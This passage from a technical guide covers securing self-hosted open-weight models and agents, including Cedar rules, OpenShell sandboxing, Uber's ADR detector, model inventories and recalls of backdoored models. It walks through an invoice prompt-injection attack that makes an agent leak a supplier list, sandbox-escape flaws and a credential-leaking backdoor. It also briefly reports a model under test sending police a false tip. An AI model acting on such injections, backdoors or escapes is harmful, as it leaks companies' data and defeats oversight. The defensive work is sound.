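  context.recipients == [resource.email] &&
  context.attachmentCount == 0
};
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the resource is what the request concerns, and the context holds other facts about the request. Here, the mail service must take the recipients and attachments from the message itself, because a deceived model could misreport them. The rule compares the full set of recipients, so sending a copy to a second address would also violate the rule.

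Cedar refuses a request unless at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. One broad permit can therefore undo a careful one. Suppose the agent can't write to new suppliers who aren't yet on file, and an engineer fixes this by adding:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"accounts",
  action == Action::"sendEmail",
  resource
);
```

The first rule no longer restricts anything, because every email matches the second. A forbid rule would override both, but Cedar skips any rule that refers to a field missing from the request, and skipping a forbid rule can let the action through. Cedar's validator can catch such mistakes in advance if the company gives it a description of its data.

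The rule also works only if the address on file is correct. If the agent is allowed to edit supplier records, a hidden instruction can make it change the address and then send the email. Each action is permitted on its own, so reviewers have to consider permissions together.

### Runtime isolation

Cedar protects only services that consult it. An agent that can run commands might bypass the harness and contact an outside website directly. NVIDIA OpenShell, a free program, runs each agent in a sandbox to prevent this.

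A separate program called the supervisor allows an outgoing connection only if the policy lists its destination, its port and the program making it. The supervisor also records a hash of each permitted program on first use, and blocks the program if its file later changes. The operating system's kernel limits which files the agent can open, and the agent runs without administrator rights.

OpenShell also keeps passwords and keys away from the agent. The agent holds a placeholder, and the supervisor substitutes the real key only in requests to services approved for that key. An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing the placeholder can't use it elsewhere.

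Some OpenShell defaults are weaker than an administrator might expect, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. Once a policy lists a website, the agent can send it any web request unless someone adds request rules. Even with those rules, OpenShell starts in "audit" mode, which logs violations but lets them through until an administrator changes the setting to "enforce". NVIDIA recommends starting with audit to find mistakes in the rules, so a company needs a date for switching to "enforce". NVIDIA also warns that data can leak through any destination the policy allows.

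OpenShell's traffic inspection can conflict with SPIFFE's certificates. OpenShell normally decrypts traffic so that it can inspect requests. If the mail service requires the agent's own certificate, the administrator has to turn decryption off for that connection, and OpenShell can then check only the program and destination. SPIFFE also offers signed tokens that are sent inside the request and still work when OpenShell decrypts it, but anyone who copies a token can use it until it expires. For each service, the company has to decide whether inspection or the stronger proof of identity matters more.

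#### How mature OpenShell is

OpenShell is usable but still new. An earlier version of the README in NVIDIA's *OpenShell* repository described it as alpha software for one developer in one environment. NVIDIA now says the 0.1.x series has a stable release schedule. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* lists version 0.1.6 on October 27, 2026 and 0.1.7 a week later. Since 0.1.6, the gateway that manages sandboxes won't start without authentication.

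OpenShell's security record is mixed. In August, NVIDIA fixed 18 flaws in OpenShell and NemoClaw, a related package for building agents, as Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reported. Two of the OpenShell flaws scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity. One of these let an attacker escape the sandbox in versions up to 0.0.33, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026).

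CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65092* (2026) describes another flaw, which let requests bypass the rules on web paths. Such attacks generally use a path like `/invoices/../payments`, which seems to lead to a permitted folder but ends in another one. Tenable's *CVE-2026-24222* (2026) describes an earlier NemoClaw flaw that attackers could exploit through prompt injection. NemoClaw did not properly restrict access to some of the host machine's settings when it created a sandbox, so injected text could make the agent read them and send them out. Limits enforced outside the model are only as reliable as the software that enforces them, so companies have to patch that software like any other.

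NVIDIA says that more than 100 organisations use OpenShell and that it could have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says its new OpenShell platform can stop AI agents*. To do so, OpenShell would have had to contain OpenAI's test agent, under rules that blocked Hugging Face or at least uploads to it. Many AI developers need access to that site, so such a rule would not necessarily have been in place. There appears to be no published independent test of how many attacks OpenShell stops.

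### Signed agent skills

A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular job. A skill for processing invoices might explain how to match an invoice to an order. Anyone who alters the skill can change how the agent behaves every time it does that job, without having to hide malicious instructions in an invoice.

NVIDIA publishes open-source skills that it has scanned for prompt injection and other risks, then signed. Each has a card describing what it does. As with signed model files, the signature doesn't prove that the contents are safe, and it doesn't cover anything a script downloads later.

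The company has to check a skill's signature each time the agent loads the skill, because the file can change after installation. NVIDIA's testers warn that an attacker who can make an agent write to its skill files may get code to run when another program uses those files. The sandbox should therefore give the agent read-only access to its skills.

NVIDIA presents these skills as a released product but has published no figures on how many malicious skills its scans catch. A company that writes its own skills would have to sign them itself.

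### Activity records

A record of what an agent did can show investigators that a harmful action began with, for example, a sentence in an invoice, but it won't stop an attack as it happens. Ordinary security software might record that a program read a file and contacted a server, but not the prompt that led to those actions.

ADR, a system Uber built for its own agents, records the user's request, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. A sensor on each computer collects these from the agent programs' log files. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *ADR* that the sensor runs once an hour and each run takes 0.182 seconds on average.

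A language model then screens every session and passes suspicious ones to a second model, which investigates them more closely. The second model can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and the company's policies. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise a support ticket, and the agent reads login keys and contacts a website. Each step could be innocent in another task, but together they don't fit the request.

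Li and colleagues tested ADR on 302 tasks based on Uber's records, 42 of them malicious. It caught 67% of the attacks and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. Three competing detectors, including LlamaFirewall, had F1 scores between a quarter and half of ADR's and raised as many as 40 false alarms. On AgentDojo, ADR caught every attack and raised three false alarms in 93 tasks. Uber built both the detector and the main benchmark, so an outside test could give different results.

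The test is also small compared with Uber's use of ADR. By the formula for clean results, zero false alarms in 260 tasks is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.1%. NVIDIA reports that ADR handles more than 200,000 sessions a day on 30,000 endpoints. At that volume, a 1.1% rate would mean about 2,200 false alarms a day.

Uber uses ADR in production on a large scale, but the detection results come from a much smaller test. Published figures for ADR's use vary. The paper gives 10,000 sessions a day on 7,200 machines. The slides for the same work, *ADR* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), date that level to October 2025 and give over 200,000 a day for 2026. The website The State of AI quotes Uber's technology chief as saying more than 50,000. Different dates or ways of counting may explain the gap.

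The public repository for Uber's *ADR* contains the sensor, the detector and the benchmark, but not the part that blocks actions or the part that generates new attacks to improve the detector. The released sensor mainly reads the logs of specific coding tools, such as Claude Code and Cursor, so the accounts agent would need its own connector.

The standard set-up also uses Anthropic and OpenAI keys, so it would send agents' records to outside providers. A company could switch the detector to a local model, but would have to repeat the tests, because Uber's results might not hold for another model. The log files need protection too. If an agent can write to its own logs, an attacker could make it erase the evidence before the next hourly collection.

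### What NOOA and DefenseClaw add

NOOA (NVIDIA Labs Object-Oriented Agent) is a harness meant to make an agent's behaviour easier to test, trace and audit. NVIDIA calls it a research framework and has put the code on GitHub. It could help a team building a new agent see where a task went wrong, but the team would still need a sandbox.

Cisco's DefenseClaw, available on GitHub since March 2026, combines security scanners with rules for blocking actions. Cisco built it for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, as a layer on top of OpenShell. It sends a record of every decision, prompt, response and tool call to Splunk's monitoring software, so a company doesn't have to connect these parts itself. These records are another store of confidential text, which needs the same access controls and deletion dates as the company's other logs.

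### What has shipped

| Tool | Available now | Announced or missing |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | Production software for program identity | Okta's related examples for agents in OpenShell |
| Cedar | Production language and rule engine | Nothing needed for the invoice example |
| OpenShell | 0.1.x releases | Parts of a wider platform that also uses NVIDIA hardware |
| NVIDIA's signed skills | Signed skills with descriptions | Published detection rates for the scans |
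| ADR | Sensor, detector and benchmark | Blocking component and attack generator |
| NOOA | Research code | A production release |
| DefenseClaw | Open-source release | Published tests of its protection |

The wider platform in the OpenShell row combines OpenShell with a monitoring product called Sentry and security functions in NVIDIA's BlueField-4 processors. NVIDIA calls the platform a reference design, a plan that companies use to build their own systems. Pogorelec (2026) reported on the OpenShell part in October, in *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*.

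Companies also have to connect these tools themselves. Campus Technology noted in August that the Open Secure AI Alliance, the group behind several of them, had not announced a single integrated platform or a release schedule.

### The invoice at each layer

Suppose the company has set up all five layers, and the model follows the white text. It reads the supplier list and tries to email it to the "audit" address. The mail service checks the agent's certificate and consults Cedar before sending anything.

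| Layer | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signed skill | Whether the invoice-processing instructions have changed | Passes, because the attack is in the invoice |
| OpenShell | Whether this program may contact the mail service | Passes, because the agent's job includes email |
| SPIRE certificate | Whether the caller is the accounts agent | Passes, because it is |
| Cedar rule | The recipients and attachments | Refuses, because the address isn't the supplier's |
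| ADR | The whole session, after the event | Records the attempt and may raise an alert |

Cedar stops this transfer. If the white text had told the agent to upload the list to a website, OpenShell would have blocked the upload unless the site was on its list of allowed sites.

If the engineer has added the broad permit for new suppliers, every layer allows the email and the list leaves the company. ADR's sensor may take an hour to collect the record, and the detector missed a third of the attacks in Uber's test.

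Limiting what the agent can read would reduce the loss. The agent needs the record of the supplier named on the invoice, not the complete list. If the harness fixes which record the agent may open before the model reads the invoice's text, the email can contain only that supplier's details. The attacker would then gain little, even with the broad email rule in place.

The careful rule also has a gap when the attacker is a real supplier or has broken into a real supplier's mailbox, because the attacker then controls the address on file. The agent could put other suppliers' bank details in an email to that address, and the email would pass every check. The company can close most of this gap by having the agent choose from a few standard messages and fill in only an invoice number, or by letting it write freely only when a person reads the email before it is sent.

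### What the limits cost

Narrow permissions make an agent less useful. Under the careful rule, the accounts agent can't attach a copy of the invoice or write to a supplier's new bookkeeper. Under the reading limit, it can't notice that two suppliers have given the same bank account, a possible sign of fraud. Staff have to do these jobs themselves or give the agent a specific new permission. Little data has been published on how many tasks agents fail because of permission rules, so a company should run the same set of ordinary invoices with and without the rules and compare how many tasks fail.

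The design in NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* requires human approval for every action that changes something. If the accounts agent enters 300 invoices a day and each approval takes 20 seconds, somebody spends 100 minutes a day approving them and will probably start doing so without reading. It would be better to let the agent make ledger entries without approval if they match an existing order and can be reversed, and to require approval for changes to bank details and for unusual recipients. If there are five of those a day, a reviewer has time to phone the supplier.

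A careless approval can also have lasting effects. When an agent in OpenShell tries to contact a destination that isn't in its policy, OpenShell blocks the request and asks an operator whether to allow it. If the operator approves, the destination stays open until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. A company can recreate sandboxes on a schedule to clear old approvals, and update the written policy to include the destinations an agent needs.

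The rules also need upkeep. In OpenShell, an administrator can change network rules while an agent is running, but new file or process rules require a new sandbox. Updating a permitted program changes its hash, so OpenShell blocks the program until someone restarts the sandbox's runtime. Version 0.1.7 changed the format of the audit log, which broke set-ups that read the old format. A company with one agent can manage this by hand, but a company with fifty needs someone whose job includes it.

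OpenShell's policy prover can help review changes. It uses formal logic to check whether a policy stays within a boundary the company has set, and if it doesn't, gives an example of an action that would cross it. The prover checks only the permissions in its model, so it couldn't find the broad Cedar rule in the mail service. To catch rules like that, the company can keep a test invoice with hidden text, invented supplier records and a recipient address the company controls, and run the test through the whole system after every change. If the email arrives, one of the rules is too broad.

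## Keeping control of many models inside one company

The checks described so far work only if someone carries them out, and a large company may have a hundred deployments run by teams that never meet. If each of 40 teams independently has a 95% chance of installing an urgent fix on time, the chance that all of them do is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

### How a company loses track

Suppose the purchasing assistant works well and other departments want something similar. Customer support downloads the same model and fine-tunes it on old tickets. The legal department takes the support team's version and trains it further on contracts. An analyst compresses the legal version to run it on a laptop. Each step takes a day or two and needs no purchase order, so the security team doesn't hear about any of them.

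A year later, the engineer who built the support model has left, and nobody knows which tickets it was trained on. Purchasing scans retrieved documents for hidden instructions, support scans only customers' questions, and legal scans nothing. One server still runs an old version of vLLM because the warnings go to the departed engineer's mailbox. If an attacker tries five injections on each of 40 assistants, each team sees at most five odd messages. A shared log would contain all 200.

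Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, says many organisations adopt open-weight models without addressing the risks. Forbes Technology Council's *The Hidden Risks Of Scaling Open AI Models Across Enterprises*, a collection of opinions from member executives, describes companies moving from experiments to broad use before deciding who oversees the models.

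There is only indirect survey evidence on how many companies lack an inventory of their models or an owner for each one. In SlashData's survey with Mozilla, which promotes open-source AI, about a quarter of developers complained about maintenance and updates. That suggests old versions stay in use.

### The Microsoft–NVIDIA paper

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models themselves. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduces it as a shared list of risks with matching evaluations and controls. The guidance is based on the view that a system's risk depends on what the company uses the model for and which safeguards surround it, not only on its open weights. The same model can therefore be acceptable in one department and unacceptable in another.

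As Markovic reports, the paper sorts risks into five categories. The table adds an example of each from the purchasing assistant.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | A hidden instruction in a contract makes the assistant email the price list |
| Data protection | An employee receives text from a file they have no right to open |
| Content | The assistant invents a notice period |
| Human and AI interaction | Staff stop checking the letters because the first hundred were correct |
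| Bias | The assistant rates foreign suppliers as less reliable without evidence |

The paper divides these categories into 30 narrower risk types. Using the same list everywhere lets the company compare departments, but assessing every deployment separately would be slow, because 40 deployments would need 1,200 judgements. If the 40 fall into six kinds of use, the company can make 180 judgements and then look for exceptions.

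Scovetta describes the work as understanding what the model is for, then what could go wrong in that use, and then what evidence and controls the company needs. For the model file, Scovetta's rule is to "establish provenance before behavior". The company first checks the signature to confirm that it has the file the publisher released, then tests it. Scovetta's reason for this order is that "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". A test result applies only to the exact file tested, so if a team can't identify the file on its server, a good result from last spring may be for a different one.

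The paper tells companies to record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk. This is stricter than assuming the model is intact and more practical than banning every unsigned model. But unless each entry has an owner and a date, the company may collect dozens of open risks and run the models anyway.

Confirming where a model came from also won't help if the original publisher is the attacker. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in a small open model. When run through OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, the model leaked a project's credentials once the trigger appeared. A company that runs open models therefore needs to decide which publishers it trusts, as well as verify that files really came from them.

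### What the management standards require

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and a supplement on generative AI (AI 600-1). ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks to applications that use language models.

| Document | What a deployer has to do | Treatment of open weights |
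|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (2023) | Keep an inventory, assign responsibility, assess and monitor risks, plan how to switch systems off | Under its general advice on third-party and pre-trained models |
| NIST AI 600-1 (2024) | Record the underlying model, its version, its provenance and how the company gets access to it | Mostly under the same general advice |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Set a policy, assess risks and impacts, justify which controls apply, audit the result and correct failures | No separate requirements |
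| OWASP list (2025) | Check models and adapters for tampering, and keep a list of components | Direct, in its entry on the supply chain |

The OWASP list is the most useful of these to an engineer who has downloaded a model, while the NIST and ISO documents are more useful for assigning responsibility for it. An outside auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers the company's management system within a stated scope, not any model. If that scope includes only customer products, the certificate doesn't cover how the company manages the purchasing assistant.

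Lists of controls can also refer to an old edition of a risk list. RAND, a research organisation, links its controls for protecting weights to OWASP's risk numbers and gives supply-chain weaknesses as number 5, but they are number 3 in OWASP's 2025 edition. RAND's controls include isolating the storage that holds the weights and regularly scanning the systems that manage them for vulnerabilities. Isolation can keep an intruder from replacing a public model's file, though it does little to keep the model secret. It also protects a model that the company has fine-tuned on its own records.

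### An inventory of deployments

NHIMG, a site about managing software identities, advises companies to document a model's assets, owners and dependencies as they would for any other production system. Each deployment needs its own record, because two teams can run the same model with different tools and data.

| Field | Entry for the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|
| Location | Server 10.20.0.5 |
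| Owner and deputy | Two named employees |
| Model file | Granite 4.2 3B at 4 bits, with its hash |
| Made from | Hash of IBM's signed original; conversion program, version and settings |
| Other parts | Chat template, tokenizer and embedding model, each with its hash |
| Software | Versions of the inference server, harness and guardrails |
| Permitted use | Drafting notice letters, but not sending them |
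| Data and tools | Supplier contracts; contract search |
| Evidence | Latest test results, open risks and exceptions |
| Next review | A date |

The rows from "Model file" to "Software" form an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, data, code and versions that make up an AI system. For a fine-tuned model, the list should also identify the training data. Programs can read and compare lists written in CycloneDX or SPDX, two common formats. After a warning that vLLM is vulnerable below version 0.22.0, a program can find every affected deployment in seconds if the entries are correct.

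Teams often fill in a form once and never update it. The entry is more reliable if the deployment process creates it and blocks a server from starting when a required field is empty. A daily job can then compare the entry with the hash and versions on the machine.

To find models that teams deployed outside the official process, the company has to scan its network for the ports that Ollama and vLLM use, and check bills for rented graphics processors, download logs and the lists of software on laptops. An amnesty for employees who come forward helps, because those who expect punishment will hide their models.

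Two searches also give an estimate of what both missed. Suppose a network scan finds 90 deployments, a search of the bills and software lists finds 80, and 60 appear in both. The second search found 60 of the scan's 90, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all deployments, the total is

N ≈ (90 × 80) / 60 = 120

The two searches found 110 different deployments, which leaves about ten undiscovered. The formula assumes that the searches miss deployments independently. But both may miss a model on a laptop that is usually switched off, so the real number of undiscovered deployments is probably higher.

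### Approval, changes and exceptions

The owner should be a person rather than a shared mailbox, with the authority to switch the deployment off, so that someone can decide what to do if a warning arrives at night. When an owner changes jobs, the personnel system can alert the deputy, and the company can suspend the deployment if nobody takes it over within, say, two weeks.

Approval should cover a particular use of a particular file. After the intake procedure establishes that a model file is fit to enter the internal store, a separate decision is needed on whether, for example, the support team may use it to answer customers. One reason to separate these decisions is that licence obligations may depend on the use. Cooley notes that using a model inside the company may carry different obligations from building it into a product for customers. Some licences also restrict using a model's outputs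 to develop a competing model, and a few require a company that modifies a model to share the result on the same terms.

A company doesn't need a committee to approve every use of a model. A model that summarises public news for one employee could get automatic approval if it comes from the store and has no tools. An assistant that reads personal data, writes to customers or changes records needs a reviewer from outside the team that built it.

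Any change to a deployment can invalidate some of the evidence for its approval. New weights require the full set of tests. A new tool or document source requires new injection tests and another review of permissions, even if the model is the same. After an update to the guardrail or server, the team can rerun a short standard set of tests and compare the results with earlier ones. The deployment process should block the change until the results are in the inventory, because a team with a deadline will otherwise postpone the tests.

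Teams will sometimes have good reasons to break a rule. For example, the support team may need an unsigned model for a launch next week. The exception should record the rule, the reason, the person who accepted the risk and the limits that apply meanwhile, such as no confidential documents. It should have an end date, after which the system stops the deployment unless someone renews the exception. If the same exception comes up for renewal a third time, the company should change either the rule or the deployment.

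### Retirement and incidents

An API vendor eventually switches off old models, but nobody does this for the copies a company runs itself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer can't revoke an open-weight release. A forgotten model can therefore run for years after its developer has stopped looking at it.

To retire a deployment, the team stops the server, revokes its keys and certificates, removes the model file from the store, and deletes the document index and any logs past their retention limit. The inventory entry should stay, with the file's hash and a list of the models derived from it. The legal department's model remains after support retires the model it came from, and someone may need to trace that connection.

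The company also has to know what would replace each model. Cooley recommends contingency plans for changes in licences, availability or regulation. The newsletter siliconsandstudio cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's leading models. Such limits could cut a company off from corrected versions of a model, though it would keep the weights it had already downloaded. A team that has tested its assistant on a second model family can switch in a day or two. Without that testing, it may keep running a model it no longer trusts.

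The inventory should record how to isolate each deployment during an incident without destroying evidence. The quickest safe step is usually to block the server's network connections and cancel the agent's credentials, leaving the machine on so investigators can copy its memory. Someone has to be able to do this at any hour without waiting for the owner's consent.

### A central gateway or separate teams

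A company can run these controls centrally. A model registry combines the internal store of approved files with their inventory entries. A gateway that all requests pass through can check keys, apply guardrails and keep one log. If a model turns out to be faulty, an administrator can block it at the gateway for the whole company in a minute.

The alternative is for each team to run its own servers, guardrails and logs. Teams know their own data and can act faster. For example, if a company-wide guardrail threshold would flag every contract, as it might, the legal department can set its own. A mistake in one team's configuration also affects only that team. But the company then depends on every team having someone with the skill and time to do this, and the 13% calculation shows how quickly small lapses add up.

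The gateway's main weakness is that everything depends on it. If it works 99.9% of the time, every assistant in the company stops for about nine hours a year. Two gateways that fail independently would reduce this to about 32 seconds (0.001² × 8,760 hours). In practice they would share settings and software, so a bad update could stop both.

A break-in at the gateway is worse than an outage, because the intruder may get the keys to every model and see every prompt. The company can limit the loss by giving the most sensitive departments a separate gateway, using short-lived keys, and storing logs on another machine that the gateway can write to but not read from. It should also patch the gateway before its other software, given how quickly attackers exploited LiteLLM.

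A gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it, so a developer who finds it slow can bypass it unless the network blocks direct connections to the models' servers. Requests to a model running on a laptop don't pass through the gateway. Tool calls may also bypass it, because the harness runs the tools itself.

Most companies with more than a few deployments do best by centralising the registry, the logs, the minimum guardrails and the ability to switch a model off. Teams can then choose their tools, strengthen the guardrails and run their own tests. A company with three models and one engineer can get most of the benefit from a shared list and a private file store.

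### A recall exercise

Suppose a publisher announces that one of its releases contains a backdoor that makes agents send out credentials. Of the company's 110 known deployments, 28 run the original file and 12 run models derived from it.

The security team searches the inventory and every server for the file's hash. It finds and stops 28 of the 40 deployments, then reports that it has removed every copy. The other 12 are still running because they use derivative models, which have different hashes. If purchasing made its 4-bit copy from this release, its assistant, the most carefully checked in the company, would be among those 12.

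If a team keeps an adapter in a separate file, a search by hash still finds the original model, because the server loads the original weights alongside the adapter. If the team merges the adapter into the weights, the result is a new file with a new hash, which a search for the original hash won't find.

To find all the models derived from a faulty one, the company needs a record that lists, for each model file, the hashes of the files it was made from. For a merged model, this includes every parent. The company searches the record for files that have the faulty file's hash listed as a parent, then for files made from those, and continues until it finds no new ones.

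| Round | What the search finds | New deployments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The original file | 28 | 28 |
| 1 | Models made directly from it, including support's | 8 | 36 |
| 2 | Models made from those, including legal's | 3 | 39 |
| 3 | The analyst's compressed copy of legal's model | 1 | 40 |

One missing entry can hide several deployments. If the support team never recorded where its model came from, the search misses that model, the legal department's version and the analyst's copy, and finds only 37 deployments. The registry should therefore reject any file without a recorded parent model, unless someone has marked it as an original release.

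The company can try to fill gaps by comparing weights. A lightly fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's, so unusually similar weights suggest that two models are related. Merging or long training weakens the resemblance. Casper and colleagues list methods for tracing models among the open technical problems of managing open weights, and call the diffuse spread of such models a defining challenge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes a proposed atlas of public repositories that would help people detect derived models. The atlas could show where a volunteer's copy came from, but it wouldn't include a model that the support team made and never published.

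A derivative may not have inherited the fault, because further training sometimes removes a backdoor and a team may have replaced a faulty chat template. Conversely, an unrelated model may use the faulty template, so the inventory needs a separate hash for each part. The team should suspend all 40 deployments and restore each one only after checking the part where the fault was found. If a backdoor's trigger is unknown, no test can show that a derivative is free of it, so rebuilding the derivative from a different original is safer.

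When a company has 40 models to stop, agents that hold credentials and can reach outside addresses come first, followed by assistants that read confidential documents. A summariser with no tools can wait an hour. Replacing the agents' credentials is also urgent, because stopping a model doesn't recover what it has already sent.

The search also can't find deployments that are missing from the inventory. If the estimated ten unknown deployments resemble the known ones, three or four of them use the faulty release. The team needs to repeat its network scan, search laptops for the files and tell all staff which model names to look for.

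The company can rehearse a recall before a real fault occurs. Someone outside the security team picks a model, secretly deploys two of its derivatives through the ordinary process, and announces that the model is being recalled. The exercise should include a weekend, and its useful results are the share of deployments found, the time until the last one stops, and the number of owners who didn't answer.

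### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor who starts with the inventory will miss servers that aren't listed in it, so it is better to pick running servers at random from a fresh network scan and check their inventory entries. If 30 servers picked this way all have correct entries, probably less than about 10% of reachable servers lack one, by the same formula as for clean test results.

The auditor should also ask people to show how a control works, since a written policy proves only that somebody wrote it.

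| Step | What to ask for | Answer that suggests a policy only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The entry for a server chosen by the auditor | "We update the list every quarter" |
| Ownership | A call to the owner, who then explains how to stop the deployment | "The AI team owns it" |
| Provenance | A fresh hash and signature check on the running file | "It came from Hugging Face" |
| Approval | The permitted use, compared with last week's requests | "The model is on the approved list" |
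| Retesting | Results dated after the latest change and tied to the current hash | "We tested it before launch" |
| Exceptions | All open exceptions, with end dates and past renewals | "We don't have any" |
| Gateway | A direct connection to a model's server, which should fail | "Everyone knows to use the gateway" |
| Retirement | A cancelled key from a retired deployment, which should no longer work | "Nobody uses it any more" |
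| Recall | The descendants of one model, found while the auditor watches | "We would search for the file" |

If a company has a hundred deployments and no approved exceptions to its rules, usually either teams are breaking the rules without asking or the rules are too loose to restrict anyone. An auditor can check by picking one strict rule, such as the signature requirement, and counting how many running models meet it.

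## Warnings, recalls and liability when no vendor is in charge

The recall exercise began with an announcement from the model's publisher. A self-hosting company can't count on getting one, because the publisher of an open-weight model usually has no contract with the companies that run it and doesn't know who they are.

### The same flaw in three products

Suppose a university researcher finds that a popular AI product adds an outside recipient to any email that mentions a certain courier. What happens next depends on where the flaw is.

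If the flaw is in open-source software such as vLLM, the researcher reports it privately to the maintainers. They change a few lines of code, release a new version and publish a CVE number. Security scanners check each company's installed versions against published CVEs, so a company can get an alert without knowing the maintainers exist. Sometimes no fix arrives, as with LMCache. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced Akrites, which gives critical open-source software a shared response team and a single disclosure process.

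The vendor of a closed model can respond to a flaw by adding a filter the same day and correcting the model later, or by going back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Every customer gets the fix without doing anything, but customers depend on the vendor to notice and disclose problems. In July, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour in September and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

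If the flaw is in open weights, the publisher can upload a corrected version and put a warning on the model's page. Neither step changes the copy on a company's server, because the server doesn't need to contact the publisher and, after hardening, can't. A company that has pinned an exact revision will keep the faulty version until somebody approves the replacement. The hosting site can delete the files to prevent new downloads, but other people may have uploaded copies. If the publisher used the Apache 2.0 licence, it also can't withdraw permission to use the model, because the licence makes the copyright grant "perpetual" and "irrevocable".

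| | Open-source software | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Maintainers | Vendor | Publisher, if it still supports the model; hosting site |
| Who can issue a fix | Maintainers, or anyone who can edit the code | Vendor | Publisher, or anyone who can retrain the model |
| How users learn of it | CVE number and scanner alerts | Vendor's notice, if it sends one | Model page, news reports, word of mouth |
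| What happens to the faulty version | Runs until each user updates | Vendor can withdraw it | Runs until each user replaces it, and survives in derivatives |

Nobody can recall old copies of an open-weight model or of ordinary software such as vLLM. The main difference is that open-weight models lack the processes that get users of ordinary software to replace a faulty version.

Replacing a model is also more work. A software patch leaves most of the program alone, whereas retraining can change weights throughout a model, so the company has to repeat its tests and rebuild every fine-tuned version. If the support team's weights are w_support, the faulty original's are w_old and the corrected model's are w_new, the team could try to carry its own training over:

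w_support,new = w_new + (w_support − w_old)

The calculation takes minutes, but the result may not keep both the correction and the support team's training, so it needs the same tests as any other new model.

### Who takes the report

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) explains that many independent researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one of the affected developers, because they lack legal protection and a channel for distributing their findings. The paper proposes a standard report form and a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone concerned.

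FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting platform, now does part of this. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how it works. Anyone can fill in a web form to produce a machine-readable report. The user then chooses where to send it, such as the model's developer, a hosting site, an incident database or a government agency. One option is CERT/CC, a long-established centre at the university that coordinates disclosure of software flaws. Its experts review the report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with every affected developer and vendor they can identify.

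Reporting a flaw to CERT/CC helps a researcher who knows only one place to send the report. It doesn't help CERT/CC find a company that downloaded the weights without registering, and it can't make a publisher repair a model it has abandoned. A company that finds a flaw itself can also use CERT/CC's form. Its report should give the hash of the exact file, the chat template and the server version, because the fault may be in a quantised copy rather than the original.

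Researchers still take a legal risk. Disclose.io examined ten US state bills on frontier AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). It found that the bills regulate developers and that none has a safe harbour to protect people from legal penalties for good-faith security research done with an AI model's help. Michigan's bill lists a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" among the risks that large developers must plan for. A cautious developer could respond by blocking legitimate security work too.

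### Vulnerability databases and model behaviour

Vulnerability databases routinely cover the software around a model, but they have no settled way to record a flaw in how the model behaves.

NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should be assigned to applications, not to model weights. It compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker uses crafted queries to extract a database's contents bit by bit. The database works as designed, and the fault lies in the application that exposed it. By the same reasoning, a model that reveals information under clever questioning is doing what its design allows, and the application should have controlled access.

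The argument fits prompt injection fairly well, since permission controls in the application can limit the damage. It doesn't fit a planted backdoor well, because two companies could run identical applications and only the one with the backdoored weights would leak data. NVIDIA also publishes open-weight models, so its own models would be among those given CVE numbers.

The organisation that runs the CVE system is leaning towards NVIDIA's position. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a draft playbook from its AI working group on when a flaw in an AI product should get a CVE number. The draft concentrates on problems such as unsafe loading of model files and prompt injection, and the group told the board that most issues arise in applications of models. CERT/CC says it can issue CVE numbers for reports that arrive through FLARE-AI, so a flaw in weights might get one, although no published rule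 guarantees it.

How researchers disclose a flaw can also depend on whether it has a fix. *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from Transluce, a group that tests AI systems, treats a problem as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could use it to do real harm soon, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Transluce classes most other problems as behavioural flaws and doesn't apply the usual security disclosure practice to them. An altered chat template would meet all three conditions, because restoring the original fixes it. A model's general readiness to obey hidden instructions would not meet the third. A backdoor in the weights is a borderline case, because the fix depends on whether a clean version exists.

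Scanners that rely on a CVE entry alone would also miss many copies, because they look for a product name and version, and only the legal department knows what its fine-tuned model is called. An entry for a model would need file hashes and a link to a record of derivatives. The format may change, since NIST asked in August for ideas on modernising the US National Vulnerability Database, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*.

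### The Open Secure AI Alliance

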